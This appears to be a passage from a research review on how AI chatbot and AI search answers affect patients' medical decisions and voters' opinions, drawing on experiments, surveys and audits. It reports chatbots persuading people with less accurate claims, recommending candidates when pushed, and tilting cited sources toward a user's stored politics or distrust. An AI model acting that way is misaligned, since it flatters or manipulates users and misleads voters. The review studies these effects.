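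The chatbot was more cautious about drugs than about tests. It added a caution 88 percent of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 91 percent of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5 percent of the time. The chatbot, rather than the patient, also usually raised these topics. It mentioned medication in 59 percent of its replies, while patients did so in 11 percent of their messages.

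Treatment shifted in the same direction:

| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

(Changes are in percentage points. On average, 87 percent of visits led to a prescription and 23 percent to a test.)

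The figures in the second column are much larger because patients used the chatbot before only 17 percent of the visits for which they had a link. To estimate the effect of using it, the researchers assumed that the link made no difference to patients who didn't open the chatbot. Even so, 27 points is surprisingly large for conversations in which the typical patient sent only one message. The estimate applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, who were younger and more often employed than average. The estimated effect of offering the chatbot is more reliable because it comes from comparing entire randomly assigned groups.

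Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern in the advice to the companies that build language models, which risk legal trouble for recommending a harmful drug but not for recommending an unnecessary test. The researchers gave the same opening messages to six well-known models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92 percent of the time, while the share for medications ranged from 10 to 56 percent. The researchers argue that a neutral summary of medical evidence would not vary so much. But there are also medical reasons for caution about medications. A patient who is about to see a doctor has little need for a chatbot's drug recommendations, and Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe.

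The effect on patients' health is largely unknown. The researchers found no sign of worse short-term results, but their only measure of this was whether patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks. Return visits fell slightly, but the drop was only marginally significant and could mean that patients recovered, felt less need for care or went elsewhere. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. Total spending did not clearly change, because patients spent less on medicine and apparently more on tests.

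The experiment is the best evidence that AI health advice can change what happens to people. However, the researchers did not assess whether the advice was right for each patient, so the experiment does not show the effect of errors. If a chatbot's general leaning can affect prescriptions, a consistent error presumably could too, unless doctors recognize it as wrong.

### What patients say they do

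About a third of American adults said in early 2026 that they use AI for health information or advice, according to a survey cited in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Of those users, 65 percent said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36 percent said they felt more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Users who prefer privacy may be especially unlikely to mention the AI's answer to a doctor.

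Less is known about whether people act on what they read. Blease and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly in the United States, who had a rare disease or a child with one. Thirty-seven said that AI had influenced their medical decisions at least somewhat, and 11 said it had contributed to a diagnosis. Seven reported some harm or other negative outcome.

The same survey found that 90 of the 115 respondents (78.3 percent) had not discussed AI information with a clinician. This figure is misleading because 52 of the respondents had never used AI for the disease and so had nothing to discuss. If all 52 are among the 90, then 38 of the 63 users (60 percent) had not discussed it. Of the 23 people who had discussed it, 14 described the clinician as supportive and nine as skeptical.

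Several respondents said they checked answers by, for example, asking for sources or comparing two or more AI tools. Blease and colleagues point out that these checks may involve only AI tools and online sources, not clinicians. Some errors also took expertise to notice, as when one parent caught an AI tool confusing two types of mutation in a genetic report.

These respondents belonged to networks for rare diseases, three quarters had a university degree, and they had seen an average of seven health professionals before getting the right diagnosis, so they are not typical patients. The closest figures for a larger group concern online information in general. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of pregnant women in which more than 80 percent said information they found online had a medium to very high influence on their decisions, but only 42 percent said they had checked such information with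 their doctors. Pregnant women usually have regular appointments, so people with fewer chances to ask may check even less.

### Case reports of harm

A 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and ended up in the hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. DeVerna and colleagues use his case to show how hard such harm is to trace. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to tell them. They never recovered the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

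The case shows that a person can come to serious harm after following what he understood to be a chatbot's advice, but not how often this happens. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. A handful of published cases among that many people could occur even if harm were extremely rare.

A lot of harm could also be going unrecorded. Doctors can report a drug's side effects to a public system, but DeVerna and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for AI answers. Only the company can see the conversation. A patient who wrongly believes that a symptom is harmless because a chatbot reassured them may never connect a late diagnosis with the chatbot. Doctors are also more likely to question and publish a strange case, such as bromide poisoning, than a tumor found three months late.

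The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behavior or to clinical harm. It treats case reports as isolated instances.

### Whether high stakes make people check

Many people told the Reuters Institute that they confirm AI answers elsewhere when the subject is health. There is less evidence that they actually do. The chest pain scenario made people more suspicious, but mainly of advice that surprised them, and the patient was fictional. The rare-disease survey better fits the idea that people take more care over health, since its respondents had a great deal at stake and many described checking as routine. But they were also unusually well educated and may have been just as careful about other subjects.

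The pregnancy survey suggests the opposite. Most of the women who answered had not asked a doctor about what they read online, even though the outcome matters enormously to them. They may have checked only the serious claims, which would be sensible, but the survey figure can't show whether they did.

High stakes may make an answer harder to judge. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero argue that anxious people have less attention available and want a clear answer quickly, so they rely more on how a message sounds. Their experiment did not test this, because none of the participants were ill. A better test would follow people facing a real decision and record whether they checked the answers that affected it. The best guess so far is that people check health answers more often than answers about films or football, but not reliably enough to catch most plausible errors.

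### The doctor as a correction

Many people who read a wrong answer about a medicine will later talk to someone trained to recognize the mistake. A doctor can also explain why the answer is wrong for that particular patient. Most topics lack this protection. People who read a false claim about a politician or the year a museum opened usually have no planned conversation with an expert who could correct it.

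But the patient first has to mention the answer, or at least the plan that came from it. Roughly 60 percent of the AI users in the rare-disease survey apparently had not. The man with bromide poisoning did tell his doctors, but only once he was in the hospital.

The Chinese experiment shows that chatbots can also influence doctors. Prescriptions and tests changed mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' own health knowledge, and largely stayed the same among those who stressed their authority. Patients presumably find it easier to tell an open doctor about an AI answer, but a wrong answer may also sway that doctor more easily. During the experiment, these doctors did not treat patients without the chatbot any differently, and once it ended, their prescriptions and tests no longer differed from those of the 62 other doctors. They seem to have been responding to individual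 patients rather than changing their general practice. The effect on patients may have lasted longer. In the following months, those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, although the drop in prescriptions faded.

Patients may also become less willing to accept a doctor's correction. Those offered the chatbot reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, and their doctors also thought they were less likely to comply. However, only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. Hospital records showed no clear change in whether patients bought their medicine or completed their tests. Doctors also found these patients easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, which should help doctors catch mistakes.

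How well doctors can correct errors in AI answers depends on the kind of error. A false alarm tends to be corrected because it sends the person to a doctor who can rule the problem out, though it causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary test. False reassurance keeps people away from the one person likely to notice the error. In the Chinese experiment, offering people the chatbot did not affect whether they turned up for their appointments. But everyone in the experiment had already booked, so it could not measure whether AI answers persuade people not to book.

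## Politics, news and contested questions

Some political questions have one right answer, such as the last day to register to vote in Michigan. Others, such as whether a city should add fluoride to its drinking water, mix facts with judgments about which risks are worth taking. An AI search answer to that kind of question can mislead people without saying anything false if it gives only one side's arguments. When there is no agreed answer, it is hard to measure whether people believe an error, so researchers usually measure whether the AI's answer changes their opinions.

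Readers also have loyalties on these questions, whereas most people who ask about a rash have no side to favor. Someone who asks about a candidate may readily accept a false claim that flatters their party and look for faults in a true one that embarrasses it.

### One-sided summaries

The best evidence that a slanted AI search answer can change opinions is an April 2025 experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, which used mock results pages. Each page was about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food, and listed 12 results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries contained only information that was already on the page.

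| What people rated | Effect of a summary of benefits | Effect of a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Their attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Their own intention to use it | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Their views on regulating it | 0.04 | 0.23 |

(Each figure is the shift toward the summary's stance, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no summary. The 0.09 and 0.04 could be chance.)

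Attitudes moved about 0.4 points in either direction on a six-point scale, so people who read opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Summaries of harms seem to have affected intentions and policy views more than summaries of benefits did, but the difference was not statistically clear. Putting a summary of harms at the top of the page instead of the middle moved attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations.

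Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. If the same is true in politics, a slanted answer would affect people looking up an unfamiliar ballot measure more than people with firm views on abortion. But participants rated their knowledge and trust after reading the page, which may have influenced their ratings.

The experiment also differs from political search. All four topics were health debates, although fluoridation and raw milk are political issues too. The links on the page did not work, and half the participants finished the study in under five minutes. The researchers measured opinions immediately, so the shifts might have disappeared by the next day. Some of the pages contained factual errors, which the researchers corrected afterward, so slant may not explain the whole effect. Li and Aral used real AI Overviews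 on subjects such as gun control, but measured trust in the text rather than opinions on the issue.

### Conspiracy theories and news

Google shows AI Overviews less often on politically sensitive subjects. In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, they appeared less than a third as often for trending searches about politics as for those about health. The overviews' claims about politics were also better supported than average, with about 6 percent unsupported by the cited pages. But the audit did not assess balance, and an overview can present only one side of an argument even when the cited pages support its claims.

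The ADM+S study of conspiracy theories shows how hard it is to judge whether an AI answer is balanced. For a week in January 2026, Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam collected search results about "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather program, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. They report in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that 12.5 percent of the AI Overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side in a legitimate debate. One said that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Critics do say this, so a fact-checker might pass the sentence, but a reader could conclude that it was reasonable to worry about a plot.

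AI Overviews about chemtrails very rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. That theory dates from the 1990s, and Google demoted search results promoting it after researchers complained in 2015, so newer theories may be the greater risk. Searches that used believers' terms also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories, so ordinary search was not a safe alternative.

The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant issues in 45 percent and sourcing problems in 31 percent. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 20 percent of the answers had major accuracy issues, such as invented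 details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

The 45 percent includes answers whose only significant issue was their sourcing, so the 20 percent is closer to an error rate. The judges worked for news organizations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which may have made them strict. The BBC's results had improved since its first study earlier in 2025. The broadcasters were still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe models that companies have since replaced.

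News is also difficult because the facts change. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites a question about a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. GPT-5 answered that five of the nine people killed were children and linked to People magazine, but the article the question was based on reported six. If the linked page had an earlier count, a reader who opened it would have found the same wrong number.

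### Foreign propaganda

AI tools have done better with propaganda than many researchers feared. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

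In an NPR test, chatbots left the false story unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7 percent), while search engines did so on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15 percent) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI answers and ordinary search results. It may understate the chatbots' lead, because NPR passed a page of results if just one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, and a reader might never open that link. However, the search engines included Russia's Yandex, which few Americans use, and the test covered only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could change the result.

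The chatbots clearly debunked the story in about three quarters of their answers, and almost a fifth were muddled. When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never reported it, and the claim came from a fake video that imitated Le Point. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph, so people who stop reading once they have an answer would have missed it.

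The summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots or the ordinary links, although they debunked most of the stories. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly got them right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

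These results fit with NewsGuard's regular tests, in which leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 28.79 percent of the time. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that this rate had doubled in a year, partly because companies had changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions. Answering more questions gives chatbots more chances both to repeat false claims and to correct them.

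Whether chatbots cite propaganda is a separate problem from whether users believe it. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press freedom group RSF found chatbots giving users content from sanctioned Russian outlets. In NPR's test, though, AI answers mostly cited state media about as often as ordinary search results linked to it.

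### Election information

Answers about voting rules are more clearly right or wrong than other political answers. In January 2024, officials and experts tested several models for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), and half of the answers were rated inaccurate by a majority of the testers. Four newer tests also found many errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers one by the company Forum AI, and anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes one by the British think tank Demos. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of chatbot-written voter guides. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes a test by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group.

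| Test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May 2026 | American elections | Almost 36% of answers had at least one factual error |
| Demos, 2026 | Three constituencies in the Scottish election | Misinformation in response to 34% of questions |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | How to vote in the American midterms | 13.9% of answers outdated or inaccurate |
| Review of 3,000 voter guides, November 2026 | American midterms | Basic information wrong at rates of up to 48% |

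The Dewey Square test is the most useful for AI search because it used real voters' questions and included AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also separated harmless errors from those that could mislead voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Misleading errors appeared in 5.9 percent of answers. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each of the seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four, which include Google's two search features, were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

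Some of these errors would be hard to notice. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. In the Demos test, AI services wrongly stated that Scottish voters needed identification at polling stations. They do need it for UK Parliament elections, so someone checking quickly could easily have found a page that seemed to confirm the mistake.

For such questions, the best place to check is the official election website. States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections from fall 2025 and winter 2026, and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official site. Its page *AI and Elections* also warns of "error rates" of 37 to 56 percent in AI Overviews. Those figures, from Oumi's test, are actually the shares of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim.

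A chatbot can also influence a vote even when it gets the rules right. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Katie McQue reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. She tested five chatbots for NPR, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when she pushed them.

### AI fact-checks

People can also use AI to check political claims they have seen elsewhere. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested this with 2,159 Americans, 40 political headlines and an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines but was wrong or unsure about most of the true ones. Overall, its verdicts did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks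 did.

The model's mistakes also made people less likely to believe true headlines that it had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its answer was uncertain. Answering "I'm not sure" can therefore make a plainly false claim seem more plausible than giving no answer.

Social media users have since made a habit of asking AI chatbots for fact-checks. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2025), Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks that users of the platform X sent to the chatbots Grok or Perplexity. When both chatbots had rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false about 14 percent of the time. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. Newer AI fact-checks seem to help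 more than the 2024 experiment suggested, although the two experiments used different claims.

AI fact-checks partly depend on human ones. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93 percent of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, and 76 percent of the rest. The stories that fact-checkers haven't covered may also be harder to judge for other reasons, but the gap suggests that AI is weakest on new and local rumors, which voters have few other ways to check.

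Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually helps. This request differs from asking "Are you sure?", which made models less accurate overall in the earlier finding, because it gives the chatbot something to do besides back down. The models in that finding were also older. Caulfield bases his advice on extensive use rather than a controlled experiment.

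### What persuasion experiments add

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion used conversation instead of search. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models trying to persuade them. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that when the researchers told GPT-4o to do this, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

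This shows that a chatbot can become more persuasive while becoming less accurate. It doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, since the same instruction also made the model offer more claims. Participants apparently did not discount the extra claims enough to cancel their effect.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, found a similar weakness before real elections. In its experiments, chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. In all three countries, chatbots supporting candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

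Some of this probably applies to search. AI search answers consist mostly of factual claims, which were what made these conversations persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a single 200-word message, about as long as many AI search answers. It persuaded people too, though a conversation was roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive. When they asked some participants again a month later, a substantial part of the conversation's effect remained. That is better evidence of lasting change than any experiment on AI search results provides.

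However, the researchers had told these models to persuade people, whereas a search engine is normally meant to summarize what it finds. Participants also spent several minutes in a discussion that responded to their own arguments, while many searchers only glance at a paragraph. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to ordinary AI search, and the experiments provide little evidence of how often its answers are slanted.

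*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. A search answer that is slanted by accident has no such intent to disclose, so it could be harder to resist.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior. It notes that in other fields, attitudes and behavior do not always change together. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, the summaries of benefits clearly changed attitudes but had no clear effect on what people intended to do.

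### Whether people check answers they dislike

Older research suggests that people examine unwelcome information more closely. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a fake saliva test for an enzyme. Students who thought their result meant health problems took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than students who thought it was good news. In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found that people put more effort into arguing against claims about gun control and affirmative action when they disagreed with them. When people could choose what to read, they favored sources on their own side.

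None of the experiments on links and checking described earlier compared welcome with unwelcome AI answers. The closest evidence is Renault and colleagues' finding that party loyalties affect which AI people ask and believe. People who asked Grok to check posts were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In their experiment, reactions to fact-checks split along party lines when participants knew that Grok had written them, but not when they knew that Perplexity had.

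If people do check unwelcome answers more, checking will remove some errors, but those that remain will more often suit the reader's politics. Suppose 100 people read a false answer that suits their politics and 100 read one that doesn't. If 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second check it, and half of the checks succeed, 95 people in the first group will keep the error, compared with 80 in the second. The extra scrutiny could also lead people to reject unwelcome answers that are true.

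The sources that chatbots cite may also match the user's views. Many chatbots now store notes about their users, and *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how such notes affect answers about the 2026 midterms. The experiment ran six models 3,000 times and gave them the same search results regardless of the note. A note that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, shifted the cited sources to the right. The note about distrust also raised the citation of sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, although the effect varied a lot between models.

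Hagar tested models, not people, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. But it points to a weakness in the usual advice to open the links. A person who distrusts the mainstream media and opens every source a chatbot cites may be checking the answer against pages the chatbot picked partly because of that distrust.

### How politics differs from health

A patient with a wrong idea about a medicine can ask a doctor. Voters can similarly ask an election office about voting rules, since it knows the deadline and has no reason to get it wrong. Professional fact-checkers and reporters address contested questions, but voters cannot consult them as they would a doctor, and often disagree about which ones to trust. A correction from a newspaper that a reader distrusts may only persuade the reader that the original claim was right.

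People can also take longer to discover political errors, or never discover them. The man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide became ill and saw doctors. A voter who turns up after the registration deadline finds out about the mistake too late to fix it. Someone who believes an invented scandal about a candidate, like those AI services produced in the Demos test, may vote on that belief and never learn that it was false.

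A wrong answer about a candidate usually does the voter little harm, unlike a wrong answer about a medicine, which can kill the person who follows it. The damage to an election depends on how many voters the errors mislead and which candidate they favor. Suppose AI answers lead 2,000 people to switch their votes in a race between two candidates. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favor either candidate, most cancel out, and the winning margin typically changes by about 90 votes. If they all favor the same candidate, the margin changes by 4,000.

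Errors in AI search answers about politics probably cancel out only partly. Different models make different mistakes, but a single widely used search engine can give millions of people similar answers to the same question. A slight slant in those answers could therefore affect an election more than a glaring error that a few people see. Medical errors don't cancel out, because one patient taking too little of a drug doesn't help another who took too much.
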